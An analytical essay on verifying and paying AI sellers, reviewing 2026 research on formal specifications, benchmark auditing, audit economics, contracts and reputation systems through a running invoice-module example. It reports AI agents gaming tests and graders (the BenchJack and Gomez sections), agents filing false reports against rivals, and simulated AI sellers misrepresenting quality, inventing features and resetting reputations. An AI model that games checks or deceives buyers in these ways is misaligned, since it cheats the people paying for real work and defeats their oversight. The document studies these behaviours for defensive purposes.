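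A buyer can rely on a work log only if the seller can't edit it, so the work may have to run on the platform's machines. Sellers may object, since the log also shows how they work. And a log with no signs of cheating doesn't prove that the module enters the right amounts.

*The Verification Horizon* explains why no single check is enough by comparing checks on cost, closeness to what the user wants and resistance to gaming. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to game, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. LLM judges are cheap and cover more, but models learn to exploit them. Human experts judge closely what the user wants and are hard to game, but they cost too much to use at scale. The team concludes that developers must keep improving their checks as models improve.

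The experiments support this conclusion for the checks the team tried, but they can't rule out a better check. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it behaves as required. A buyer doesn't need such a procedure, because it can refuse any program the seller supplies without a proof of correctness.

### What a proof covers

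A machine-checked proof shows that a program obeys a specification on every input the specification covers. A separate program called a verifier checks the proof, so the buyer doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. A module that stores 20 answers could not pass, because the proof would also have to hold for all the other invoices.

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) presents formal specifications for all 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified. One repair concerned a plotting library that cut off the top of some histograms. Its specification requires the box around the plot to contain every point and each of the box's four sides to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, an enormous box would satisfy the specification.

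An AI agent turns a bug report into a specification by reading the report, the official fix and the benchmark's tests, then drafting the rules the repaired code must obey. It then translates the repaired code and the faulty code into a language the verifier can handle. The repaired version must satisfy the specification, and the faulty version must fail it. Proving everything the repair relies on would take too long, so the agent writes down assumptions about the unchanged functions and tests them on random inputs.

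The researchers used several further checks to find faulty specifications. They made small changes to the correct program, one at a time, and required the specification to reject most of the altered versions. AI auditors searched for correct programs that the specification would reject and wrong ones it would accept. Another check ran the translated repair and the real one on at least 100,000 generated inputs to find any differences. Specifications that failed were revised until all 500 passed.

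Ma and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same repairs. Without help, it produced patches that passed the hidden tests on 425 of the 500 tasks (85%). AI auditors searched those 425 patches for cases where the patch behaved wrongly and the official fix behaved correctly, and found them in 134 patches (31.5%). The paper gives 26.8% because it divides by all 500 tasks.

When the agent received a correct specification and a verifier, it passed the hidden tests on 95% of tasks, averaged over three verification systems. It still succeeded on 94% when it also had to prove its code correct. The specification helped partly by revealing which functions to edit. In the main results, agents given only that information passed 88.2% of tasks, leaving about 7 points attributable to the rest of the specification. In four repeated runs reported in an appendix, they averaged 92.3%, leaving only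 about 4 points.

Writing the specification was much harder for the agent than satisfying it. Agents that wrote their own passed the hidden tests on 84% to 86% of tasks, no better than agents without a specification. They could usually prove that their code met the specification they had written, but in a separate test the auditors accepted only 56% of the model's specifications. Most of the rejected ones covered only part of the behaviour the repair required.

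A proof therefore moves the gap from the tests to the specification. Suppose the firm's specification requires the amount entered to equal the sum of the items plus tax, but doesn't cover credit notes. A module could have a valid proof and still enter every credit note with the wrong sign. The firm should write the specification itself or commission it from someone other than the seller, who could leave out whatever is expensive to build. The firm can then use the same specification with every seller.

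The proof also covers a translation of the program, while the firm runs the original. *SWE-PROOF* used language models to judge whether the two matched, so its result still depends partly on their judgment. Nobody can write a formal rule for what text a blurred scan shows. A proof could cover the invoice module's arithmetic and bookkeeping, but the firm would still have to test how well the module reads invoices.

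Plain-language specifications may take less work to write, but the evidence on how much they help is mixed. Agents with a structured English specification passed the hidden tests on 97.8% of tasks, but only 80% after the auditors searched for errors. Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap left by tests. However, the auditors never ran the same search on the patches that came with proofs, so the comparison is somewhat biased against the English specifications.

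Checking a finished proof took only 6 to 26 seconds on average, depending on the verification system. Most of the difficulty is in writing the specification. The researchers' method starts from a known correct fix, which a firm ordering a new module doesn't have. The method also failed on 22 of 266 larger tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, mostly because the official fix only renamed or moved code. Such a change doesn't affect the program's results, so a specification of those results can't be used to check whether the change was made.

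### Attacking the check before using it

Even good tests, hidden or not, can let bad work through if the seller can interfere with the program that runs them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that looks for such weaknesses before a benchmark goes into use. Its AI agent studies how the benchmark assigns scores, lists possible flaws, and then tries to get a high score without doing any of the tasks. It can take only actions open to an ordinary entrant.

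The researchers ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. It reported 219 flaws, with at least one major flaw in every benchmark, and got nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a task. The most serious flaws usually came from poor separation between the agent and the grader, which put every task at risk. Many of the others affected only one task.

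After another AI agent had repaired each benchmark, almost all the original attacks stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones. After this second search, the share of exploitable tasks remained below half its original level on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues repeated the process on four of the better-designed benchmarks. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks on each were exploitable, and BenchJack could no longer exploit any tasks on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. Benchmarks with weaker designs would need rebuilding, because the repairs left the agent and the grader too closely connected.

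A result of zero means only that BenchJack found nothing more. The attacking and repairing agents both ran on Claude Code, so they may have missed the same things. The audit also measures what an agent determined to game the tests could do, whereas Luo and colleagues counted unearned passes by agents that were trying to complete the tasks.

The firm's acceptance procedure is a small benchmark, and the firm could audit it the same way before posting the job. It would ask an agent to pass the tests without building an invoice reader, and fix whatever made that possible. It should also keep the program that compares the entries on a machine the seller's code can't reach.

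### Letting the seller report a bad test

Sellers may notice faulty tests before the buyer does. The Qwen team found that tasks no attempt could solve were much more likely to have unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. A job that every seller fails may therefore be badly specified rather than hard.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested whether coding agents would report such faults instead of gaming the tests. Eight models worked on nine programming problems with known defects in the tests or in the program that checked answers. Some agents had a tool for sending a report to a human reviewer, some had a written policy against gaming, and some had both. Each row of the table covers 360 runs.

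| What the agent had | Runs with gaming | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% | – |
| A short instruction not to game the tests | 16.9% | – |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| The written policy | 9.7% | – |
| The policy and the tool | 5.3% | 26.4% |

With both the policy and the tool, six of the eight models stopped gaming the tests, and all remaining cases came from two Gemini models. Agents solved about as many problems as before, at about the same cost. All but one of the 154 reports identified the real defect. Even without the tool, agents often noticed problems. They raised concerns about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44% of all runs, but in only 12% of their submitted answers.

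The drop in gaming may be smaller for other models and tasks. Gomez chose the eight models from 14 because they had gamed in at least 8% of their baseline runs, then used those same runs for comparison. That probably makes the 23.6% too high for models in general, and some of the later drop could be chance. The rates also count any change to the test files as gaming, even in the 70 runs where the submitted solution was correct. The agents' instructions said that reporting was always better than gaming, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the advice.

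No payment depended on the agents' choices either, and agents with both the policy and the tool learned that a report would not count as a failure. Suppose instead that a paid seller has built a sound invoice module and finds that one of the firm's tests is wrong. Changing the module to pass that test earns the seller a profit of 4, as in the earlier example. Reporting the fault earns it 5 if the firm agrees and pays, but it loses the 10 it spent if the firm disagrees and closes the job. On average, reporting is more profitable only if the firm will agree more than 93% of the time.

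The firm can change this by letting the seller adjust its module and resubmit after an unsuccessful report. The seller then earns at least 4 whether or not the report succeeds, and the only downside of reporting is the delay. But a seller that intends to game the tests still earns 13 by saying nothing, so the channel mainly helps sellers that already want to do the work properly.

Paying a bonus for reports would give more sellers a reason to use the channel, but it would also reward complaints about good tests. A seller could blame the tests for its own bad work, and the firm would have to investigate each claim. Gomez cites research by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors. The 153 accurate reports came from agents working alone, with no rivals and nothing to gain from a false report.

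## How should a buyer pay, and how often should it inspect?

The most reliable checks cost too much to use on every delivery, but using them on some may be enough. Suppose the firm's bookkeeper can audit an invoice module by running it on last month's real invoices and checking every entry by hand. The firm keeps the price of 15 in escrow until the module has passed the 20 tests, then decides at random whether to order an audit. If the bookkeeper finds that the seller gamed the tests, the seller loses the 15 and pays a penalty *F*.

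### The audit rate that removes the gain

Gamed work earns the seller 13 when nobody audits it. If the firm audits a share *a* of its jobs and the bookkeeper makes no mistakes, the average profit from gaming is

13 − *a*(15 + *F*)

Sound work earns 5 with or without an audit, so gaming is no longer the better choice when

*a* ≥ 8/(15 + *F*)

A seller saves 8 by gaming, and an audit can cost it 15 + *F*, where *F* is the penalty. The firm has to audit 53% of jobs if there is no penalty, but only 20% if the penalty is 25.

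Audits deter cheating only if the seller has something to lose. Under x402, the seller is paid before the buyer can check the work, so a seller caught cheating loses only the penalty unless the buyer can get its payment back. Under *Diagon*'s rule that a buyer must pay at least half the bid, the seller here would lose only 7.5 of its payment, and without a penalty even auditing every job would not be enough to deter cheating.

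Raising the price discourages gaming a little when the firm audits some jobs, though it had no effect when nobody inspected. With no penalty, raising the price from 15 to 18 lowers the required audit rate from 53% to 44%. The firm then pays 3 more on every job to avoid about nine audits per 100 jobs, which saves money only if an audit costs more than about 34.

The firm gains 5 on each sound module before paying for audits. If it audits 53% of modules, it loses money once an audit costs more than about 9.4. If it audits 20%, it could spend up to 25 on each audit without losing money.

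### Honest sellers pay for the audit's mistakes

Suppose the bookkeeper catches 90% of gamed modules but also fails 10% of sound ones. Audits then cost a gaming seller 0.9*a*(15 + *F*) on average and an honest one 0.1*a*(15 + *F*). Only the difference discourages gaming, so the firm needs

*a* ≥ 8/(0.8 × (15 + *F*)) = 10/(15 + *F*)

| Penalty | Audit rate, no mistakes | Audit rate, with mistakes | How often a sound module fails | Seller's loss each time |
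|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 67% | 1 job in 15 | 15 |
| 25 | 20% | 25% | 1 job in 40 | 40 |
| 85 | 8% | 10% | 1 job in 100 | 100 |

The honest seller's average profit falls from 5 to 4 in every row, but a larger penalty makes its losses rarer but bigger, which could bankrupt a small seller. If the bookkeeper wrongly failed more than about 35% of sound modules, honest sellers would lose money on average at a price of 15, whatever the penalty.

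### Why penalties stay small

Economists who study contracts usually assume *limited liability*, meaning a seller can lose its fee but can't owe the buyer anything more. Under that assumption *F* is zero, and the firm goes back to auditing 53% of jobs even if its bookkeeper never makes a mistake.

The assumption fits many AI sellers, because a firm can't collect a penalty from an agent whose owner it can't identify. If a new account costs 1, a seller that owes 25 can abandon its old account and lose only 1, so the firm has to audit 50% of jobs. The deceiver in *Agent Bazaar* replaced its identities in much the same way. The firm could demand a deposit of 25 before work begins, though some honest sellers couldn't afford one. Losing its reputation can also penalize a seller that can't easily drop its old name.

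If the firm receives the penalties, it has an extra reason to fail good work, so sellers would trust an audit more if the penalties went to a third party.

### Will the buyer keep inspecting?

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI systems, starting from Becker's 1968 work on crime. In its model, one AI system produces answers and another decides whether to audit them. The equilibrium audit rate is the gain from misconduct divided by the difference between the rewards for passing and for failing, which has the same form as 8/(15 + *F*).

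The auditor also responds to incentives. Suppose an accurate audit costs 2. Catching a gamed module saves the firm 11, because it keeps the payment of 15 but gives up a module worth 4. An audit pays for itself only if more than 2/11, or 18%, of deliveries are gamed. When every seller works honestly, the firm saves money by skipping audits, which makes gaming profitable again.

If the firm decides afresh each time whether to audit, about 18% of work is gamed in the only equilibrium. The firm audits 53% of jobs when there is no penalty and 20% when the penalty is 25. A larger penalty that goes to a third party therefore reduces the number of audits but not the amount of gaming.

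The firm does better if it can commit to an audit rate. With a penalty of 25 and a promise to audit 20% of jobs, it earns 5 − 0.4 = 4.6 per job, compared with about 2.1 if it decides whether to audit each time. It could make the promise credible by paying the bookkeeper in advance or by letting the platform choose which jobs to audit.

Agarwal and colleagues instead propose adjusting the rewards of both the system that does the work and the system that checks it as their behaviour changes. They trained copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write and check code this way, and report up to 52% fewer hallucinations than with their best alternative. But the developer controls the rewards in training, so a buyer can only change what it pays.

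### Paying by measured quality

A buyer can also make payment depend on measured quality. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, consider a seller that charges per token and can secretly answer with a cheaper model. They propose that the buyer score the answers with an automatic evaluator, such as a test suite or an LLM judge, and pay a non-negative amount announced in advance for each score. The seller then uses the model with the highest expected profit.

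In the simplest case, the buyer pays *w* for a pass and nothing for a fail. If the better model passes with probability *s*, the cheaper one passes with probability *f*, and the better one costs *c* more to run, the seller will use the better model when

*w* ≥ *c*/(*s* − *f*)

The firm could test each module on a random sample of invoices, pay only if it passes, and keep the module either way. Suppose sound modules pass 95% of the time. The table shows the smallest payment that makes sound work profitable and at least as attractive as gaming.

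| Chance that a gamed module passes | Payment for a pass | Average pay for a sound module | Firm's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 12.3 | 11.7 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 17.8 | 16.9 | 3.1 |
| 60% | 22.9 | 21.7 | −1.7 |

Saig and colleagues prove that a buyer can make up for a noisy evaluator by paying more. In this example, paying more stops being worthwhile once gamed modules pass more than 57% of the time. If gamed modules pass as often as sound ones, as they can on the 20 visible tests, no payment is high enough to make up for the evaluator's noise.

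The difference *s* − *f* equals one minus the sum of the false-fail and false-pass rates. A buyer can therefore keep its largest payment small by using the check with the smallest sum of error rates. Saig and colleagues extend this link between contracts and statistical tests to sellers with many models and evaluators with many possible scores. The buyer doesn't need to know the seller's costs, only an upper limit on the difference between them. In calculations with benchmark data, not knowing the exact costs added little to the buyer's expense.

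For a conversation task scored by an LLM judge, the best rule found was to pay nothing for a poor answer, a fixed amount for an ordinary one and extra for an exceptional one. For code, the payments depended on the models' relative success rates, not on the difficulty of the task. These calculations assume that both sides know how often each model gets each score, which they could learn from past results.

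### Paying for a second look

An accurate evaluator may cost too much to use every time. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) study contracts in which the buyer sees a cheap signal first and then decides whether to buy a better one. The buyer announces which signals will lead to a second check, what it will pay if there is no second check, and what it will pay for each combination of results if there is one. For the firm, the 20 tests would be the cheap signal and the bookkeeper's audit would be the better one.

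The researchers assume limited liability, and that higher scores are relatively more likely to come from better models. Under these assumptions, a computer can find the best contract quickly if there are only a few models or a few possible results. It can also do so if the buyer wants the most expensive model and the two checks give independent results for any given model, in which case the buyer needs to pay for only one combination of results. Outside these cases, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

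The second check can cost as much as the buyer would gain from the trade. In one of the paper's examples, good work costs the seller 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, the cheap signal is uninformative, and the second check costs 1. The buyer pays 1 to the seller and 1 for the check, so it gains nothing overall.

The firm could audit modules at random and offer large rewards for passing, since limited liability prevents it from imposing penalties. It would pay nothing for an unaudited module and 10/*a* for one that passes an audit, where *a* is the audit rate. The reward is 100 at an audit rate of 10% and 10,000 at 0.1%. The seller would still cover its costs on average, and the firm would spend almost nothing on audits. But few sellers could afford to work unpaid on 999 jobs out of 1,000, and the firm might not have 10,000 when a reward was due.

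Saig and colleagues show that the buyer avoids these extreme contracts if it can't commit to an audit rate in advance, or if an audit can only lower the payment, as in the firm's first scheme without a penalty. Under either restriction, random checks never cost the buyer more than a fixed rule for when to check, and sometimes cost less.

They also calculated contracts from real benchmark data. In the first case, a buyer wanted answers to questions from AlpacaEval, a collection of 805 prompts, and the seller could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The cheap signal was whether an answer had more than 250 characters. The better check compared the answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo, and the researchers assumed that a winning answer was worth $2 to the buyer.

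The best contract paid $0.03 for an answer longer than 250 characters without checking it. The buyer checked every shorter answer and paid $0.47 if it won the comparison. A profit-maximising seller would then use GPT-4o, and the buyer would gain an average of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than with the best non-adaptive contract. The seller could only choose between the three models, so the calculation doesn't show whether it could earn more by padding short answers past 250 characters.

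The second case used the success rates of six OpenAI models on SWE-bench. When further tests were cheap, the best policy was to run them after a model had passed all the initial tests. When they cost more, it was better to run them only after the model had failed all the initial tests, and when they cost too much, it was best to run none. The best combination was three initial tests and a second suite of 17. The researchers generated the test results from each model's average success rate, which made the two sets of results independent, but real test results may not be independent.

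### Hidden models and customers who leave

Two other papers from 2026 deal with choices these contracts leave out. Sreenivas and Larson study a seller that hides both its model and its token use. The buyer pays the seller a share of the answer's value, and a larger share leads the seller to spend more tokens.

One example uses two small Llama models whose accuracy on mathematics problems levels off at 50% and 82%. The better model costs four times as much per token, a ratio the researchers chose so that the seller would switch models at some share. In theory, the seller switches to the better model when its share reaches 37%. A seller that learned by trial and error switched at 41%. The fitted figures imply that a buyer who could see which model was running would do best by offering only about 23%.

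Adding a fixed fee wouldn't change the seller's choice. The cost of checking every answer doesn't affect the best share either, though a high cost can make the deal unprofitable. Sreenivas and Larson leave random checks for future work.

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies customers who can quit whenever they like. If a customer pays per success and leaves after the first one, the seller collects a single payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lowest cost per success. In the paper's data, Claude Opus 4.1 cost about 3.4 times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but succeeded only 1.2 times as often. A contract that pays only for a perfect record also fails, because a customer who leaves after the first failure pays nothing.

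The proposed solution is for the customer to pay a fixed amount on leaving if the record of successes and failures is at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheaper one. If the promised model succeeds on 61% of tasks and the cheaper one on 50%, the seller gets paid when more than about 56% of the tasks succeeded. A customer who leaves after the first failure therefore owes the payment if at least two tasks succeeded before it. The payment has to be larger when the models are harder to tell apart.

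An honest seller can miss out on payment through bad luck, and the buyer must offer a larger payment to make that less likely. The basic contract also requires the buyer to know both models' success rates. Velasevic and colleagues describe an approximation that needs only a promised level of quality. They assume the buyer has enough bargaining power to set the terms, which a small firm buying from a large AI company would rarely have.

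### Do AI sellers respond to these payments?

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) simulates a personal assistant that works through 3,000 tasks and can falsely claim success. The return in the table is the value of successful tasks divided by the cost of computing, delays and checks. Net value is the value of successful tasks minus those costs and what the assistant earns.

| Payment rule | Tasks that succeeded | False share of claimed successes | Return on resources | Net value |
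|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 54.4% | 33% | 7.09 | 5,269 |
| Bonus for every claimed success | 54.7% | 33% | 7.12 | −3,166 |
| Bonus for verified success, with every task checked | 63.2% | 15% | 5.06 | −766 |

Paying a bonus for unverified claims left true success unchanged and cost a great deal. Checking every task raised success but lowered the return on resources. A version that chose the model and the amount of checking for each task did much better, with 81% success and a return of 16.67, but it also changed several other things.

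The simulated assistant chooses its effort to maximise a formula in which pay is a main term, so these results illustrate the theory but don't test language models. They are also a poor illustration of how checks motivate sellers, because average effort stayed below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 under all three rules. The extra successes therefore didn't come from harder work. One source of them is the simulator's formula for success, which favours checked tasks.

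In a separate experiment, Su tested two real models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 60 tasks such as scheduling meetings and reading tables. Telling DeepSeek that its bonus and continued employment depended on success changed its success rate from 90% to 87%, a difference that could easily be chance. Sending the more valuable tasks to Kimi, with more room to think and a second try after a failure, raised success to 100% but cost 4.8 times as much, and value per unit of cost fell from 6.64 to 1.62. All the improvement under ordinary instructions came from 15 scheduling tasks. The models almost never falsely claimed success.

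Su had no way to pay a model, so the experiment tested only the promise of a bonus. Like Belotti and colleagues' earlier result, it suggests that writing the payment rule into a seller agent's instructions will have little effect. An audit can still work through the firm that owns the agent, because the firm keeps whichever version earns more. The condition *a* ≥ 8/(15 + *F*) compares average profits, so it applies whether or not the agent understands it.

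However, an owner that learns from experience may need many jobs to notice the difference. When the firm audits 20% of jobs and charges a penalty of 25, a seller has a 33% chance of delivering five gamed modules without a single audit. When the firm audits 53% and charges no penalty, that chance is about 2%. The two schemes are equally effective against a seller that calculates its expected payoff, but sellers that learn from experience learn faster from frequent audits with small losses.

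### When sellers game the final check

All these contracts rely on a final measurement that the buyer trusts. Most of the calculations let the seller choose a model or an amount of effort, but not a way to fool the evaluator. If a seller learns to produce work that costs little to make but scores well, past data on how often each model gets each score will no longer predict what the buyer receives. The extra payment for exceptional answers would then go to whichever seller was best at fooling the evaluator.

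Suppose sellers find out how the bookkeeper works, and the share of gamed modules caught falls from 90% while 10% of sound modules still fail. Even auditing every job then stops working once the catch rate drops below 30% with a penalty of 25, or below 63% with no penalty. If the catch rate falls to 5%, audits make matters worse, because honest sellers lose more from them than gaming sellers do.

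A second check helps only if the same trick doesn't fool both. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of gamed work will together miss 1%, but if both miss the same work, they will still miss 10%. Su multiplies miss rates this way to set a limit on gaming, so the limit depends on the checks being independent. Two LLM judges may not be, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

Fooling the audit must also cost the seller at least 8, the amount that gaming saves, or the audit won't protect the firm. If a seller can get a gamed module past the bookkeeper every time by spending another 3, it earns 10 without any risk, twice what sound work pays. An audit that uses the firm's own recent invoices should be expensive to fool, because the easiest way to enter them all correctly may be to write a module that works.

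The firm can measure the bookkeeper's error rates by mixing in modules whose quality it already knows. If the bookkeeper catches 12 of 20 gamed modules and fails 2 of 20 sound ones, it catches an estimated 60% of gamed modules and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. At those rates, even auditing every job would not be enough without a penalty, and with a penalty of 25 the firm would have to audit 40% of jobs. This test covers only tricks the firm knows about, so the firm has to add new ones as it discovers them.

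## Do reputations, warranties and platform records keep sellers honest?

A seller that expects more work has something to lose besides the fee for the current job. In the invoice example, a gamed module earns the seller 13 instead of 5. Suppose buyers always discover a gamed module before the seller's next sale and never use that seller again. Suppose also that the seller values each job at a fraction δ of the one before, because later money is worth less and the business may not last. Gaming then gains the seller 8 today but costs it 5 on every later job, so it doesn't pay if

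8 ≤ 5δ/(1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least 8/13, or about 0.62. At δ = 0.9, the later profits are worth 45, so gaming is unprofitable even if buyers discover only 18% of gamed modules. A seller that plans to close after this job has a δ of zero, so ratings can't deter it.

### How sellers escape a bad record

Late ratings weaken the threat of losing future sales, because a seller can keep gaming until the first bad rating appears. At δ = 0.9, a seller that gets away with five gamed modules and never sells again earns 53 in today's money, compared with 50 for doing honest work forever. An AI seller can also serve many customers at once, so it may make hundreds of sales before anyone complains.

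A seller that can start again under a new name loses only the difference between what buyers pay established sellers and what they pay unknown ones. At δ = 0.9, buyers would have to pay no more than about 6.1 for a newcomer's first job to deter gaming. A seller that gamed a job would then gain 8 now but receive 8.9 less for its next job, a loss worth 8 today. At that price, however, an honest newcomer would lose 3.9 on its first job. *Agent Bazaar*, by contrast, gave each new identity a higher reputation than the deceiver's older ones had.

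Fake reviews can be cheap when sellers can buy from themselves. In the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues examined on Base, the network fee averaged about a quarter of a cent. If a platform accepted reviews only from paying customers and took 10% of each sale, the cost of a fake review for a module priced at 15 units would rise to 1.5 units.

A good record can also hide a change of model. Suppose 95% of a seller's 200 ratings are positive, and it switches to a cheaper model that pleases only half its customers. Its overall share of positive ratings stays above 90% for about 25 more ratings, or 250 if it started with 2,000. Giving recent ratings more weight, as Apify does, shortens this period, but it also helps a seller recover sooner from bad ratings.

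Even a genuine rating is only a proxy for quality, because it records what the customer noticed. A seller can raise it by choosing customers with simple invoices or by asking for a rating before the first annual accounts. Buyers may also misuse what they know about a seller. In *Diagon*, agents that could see model names traded mostly with their own kind.

### A warranty with money behind it

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* compares ratings alone with ratings plus a warranty. In its simulated market, ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The platform fixed the prices, and buyers learned the true quality right after each purchase.

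| What the seller delivers | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, sold as high | 4 | 4 |
| Low quality, sold as low | 1 | 1 |
| Low quality, sold as high | 6 | −4 |
| Low quality, sold as high, and the buyer enforces a warranty | −2 | 3 |

Each seller could spend only 18 a round on production, which made cheating even more tempting. With that budget, a seller could make nine low-quality units and earn 54 by passing them off as high quality, or make four high-quality units and earn 16.

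In the market without warranties, the researchers asked every seller in every round whether it would exploit each of five weaknesses in the rating system. The percentages are averages over five runs.

| Weakness | What the seller could exploit | Answers in favour of exploiting it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | The last round has no later sales to lose | 100% |
| Re-entry | A fresh start clears bad ratings | 63% |
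| First rounds | Buyers have no ratings to go by yet | 43% |
| Unequal stakes | A seller can build a good name cheaply and exploit it later | 23% |
| Delay | Ratings appear some time after the sale | 16% |

These are answers to hypothetical questions with two options, and some of the questions were poor. In the re-entry question, every seller was told that it had committed fraud and collected many bad reviews, even if it hadn't. The question about unequal stakes asked whether the seller would cut its prices, which isn't dishonest and wasn't possible in this market. The sellers did act on some of the reputation system's weaknesses, though. They reset their reputations about 11 times per run, and 26% of the units they listed were low-quality goods advertised as high-quality. People also cheat when they are about to leave a market. According to the paper, Cabral and Hortaçsu found in 2010 that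 negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left.

The warranty lets a seller stake 8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer can pay 1 to challenge the claim and receives the stake if the claim is false. Cheating under warranty earns less than honest high-quality work if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. Buyers have good reason to challenge false claims, because each successful challenge gains them 7.

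The researchers ran each version of the market five times. With the warranty, false sales fell from an average of 46 per run to 14, or from 13% of all sales to 3%. Sellers' total profit rose from 1,234 to 1,625, and buyers' total gain rose from 776 to 1,485.

It is hard to say why the warranty worked. Buyers in this market bought everything on offer, whatever its rating, so the experiment can't show whether ratings would keep sellers honest if they affected sales. A seller could also decline to offer a warranty, cheat and keep its profit of 6. According to the paper, a seller that only maximised profit would have cheated in both versions. The improvement is therefore better evidence of how GPT-4o responds to rules about warranties than of how strong the incentive was.

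If buyers refused claims of high quality that came without a warranty, sellers would have an incentive to be honest, because an honest seller would get its stake back, while a cheat would either lose its stake or find no buyers. The paper also cites some evidence from an experiment with AI sellers and human buyers, in which warranties also reduced cheating, and from a study of eBay, where enforced buyer protection did better than reputation alone.

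The researchers also pressured sellers by posting messages in their shared channel about higher platform fees, a price war or a loan payment due in seven days. The table gives the average number of false sales over five runs.

| Message | Ratings only | Ratings and warranty |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

All three figures for ratings alone are far below the 46 in the market without messages. Sellers could talk to each other in these runs but not in the earlier ones, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pressure. The paper suggests that the warranty did little in the price war because lower margins make honesty less attractive. But the message changed no prices, so actual margins stayed the same.

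This warranty would be harder to use for software, because these buyers knew the quality at once and software buyers may take longer to discover it. If only 20% of firms discovered a gamed invoice module before the warranty expired, the seller would have to stake at least 40, more than twice the price, to make gaming unprofitable.

### Penalties based on complaints

A platform often can't establish whether a seller's claims are true, but it can count complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a reputation penalty that uses nothing else. If a seller misleads a share *H* of its buyers, the platform sees a complaint rate of about

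*D* = *pH* + *q*(1 − *H*)

where *p* is the chance that a misled buyer complains and *q* is the chance that a satisfied one complains by mistake. The seller then loses reputation equal to

*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

Here *r* is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall strength of the penalty. The platform ignores complaints up to a tolerance τ so that mistaken complaints don't hurt honest sellers. It sets τ slightly above the complaint rate of the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works only if enough sellers are nearly honest. A seller also regains some reputation each round.

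The factor λ makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers check these sellers' claims less and so complain less when misled. In the experiments, λ was about 3.6, so a seller with a perfect reputation lost 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as one with no reputation left. The platform never learns which buyers were misled, so it can't estimate λ from complaints and has to assume a value.

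Yang and colleagues derive these settings and calculate how much harm a perfectly calculating liar could do without a penalty, but they don't prove that honesty is a seller's best strategy. If half of misled buyers complain, 5% of satisfied ones do and the tolerance is 7.5%, a seller can mislead about one buyer in 18 without a penalty. If only 7% of misled buyers complain, a seller can mislead every buyer without exceeding the tolerance. Sellers of faulty invoice modules might be in that position for months.

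To test the penalty, the researchers had AI sellers write listings for products from real catalogues. The sellers ran on four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, and saw only some of each product's true features. A simulation generated the complaints and made sales depend on reputation. For all four models, the new penalty gave a better combination of few misled buyers and little harm to honest sellers than five other penalties or no penalty. Honest sellers kept all their sales under the new penalty and 89% to 96% under the others.

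The penalty did much less to make sellers honest. In these comparisons, sellers also received a short note whenever their reputation fell, telling them to reverse what they had just changed. In a separate experiment, some sellers instead got a neutral note of similar length at the same times, and the penalty then hardly changed how much they made up. With a version of the real note that stayed in the instructions, the share of added features that were invented fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

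Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty, because sellers that could lie without losing reputation kept lying. But those sellers never received the real note, so the experiment can't show whether sellers were honest to protect their sales or because the note told them what to do. A platform also can't normally write notes into a seller's instructions. The seller's owner might do so if falling sales made it worthwhile, and the penalty would then influence the seller through its owner.

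### Paying sellers for accurate descriptions

In *LLM eBay*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose rewarding a seller when its description matches what the platform measures. Sellers in their market offer fine-tuned models, which are existing language models trained further on particular texts. A buyer who wants a model to write in a certain style can save computing by starting from one with a similar style.

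The seller describes its model's style as a list of numbers. The platform gives the model hidden prompts, measures the style of its answers the same way, and shows buyers the average of the claim and the measurement. If *p* is the posted price and *d*² is the squared distance between the claimed and true styles, the seller receives on average about

*p* × (1 + 0.6 × (1 − *d*²))

At a price of 10, a seller earns about 16 per sale for an accurate claim and 13 for a claim with a *d*² of 0.5. The measurement is noisy, so a floor guarantees the seller at least 8.8. Under the formulas, the buyer pays only the posted price, so the extra money has to come from the platform.

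Honesty is a seller's best choice only if a false claim wouldn't attract enough extra customers to make up for the lower payment per sale. Suppose a seller makes a profit of 10 per sale with an accurate claim and 7 with a false one. If the accurate claim attracts ten customers and the false one attracts 15, the seller earns 105 by lying instead of 100. Shen and colleagues prove the general version of this condition for sellers that neither manipulate the measurement nor act together.

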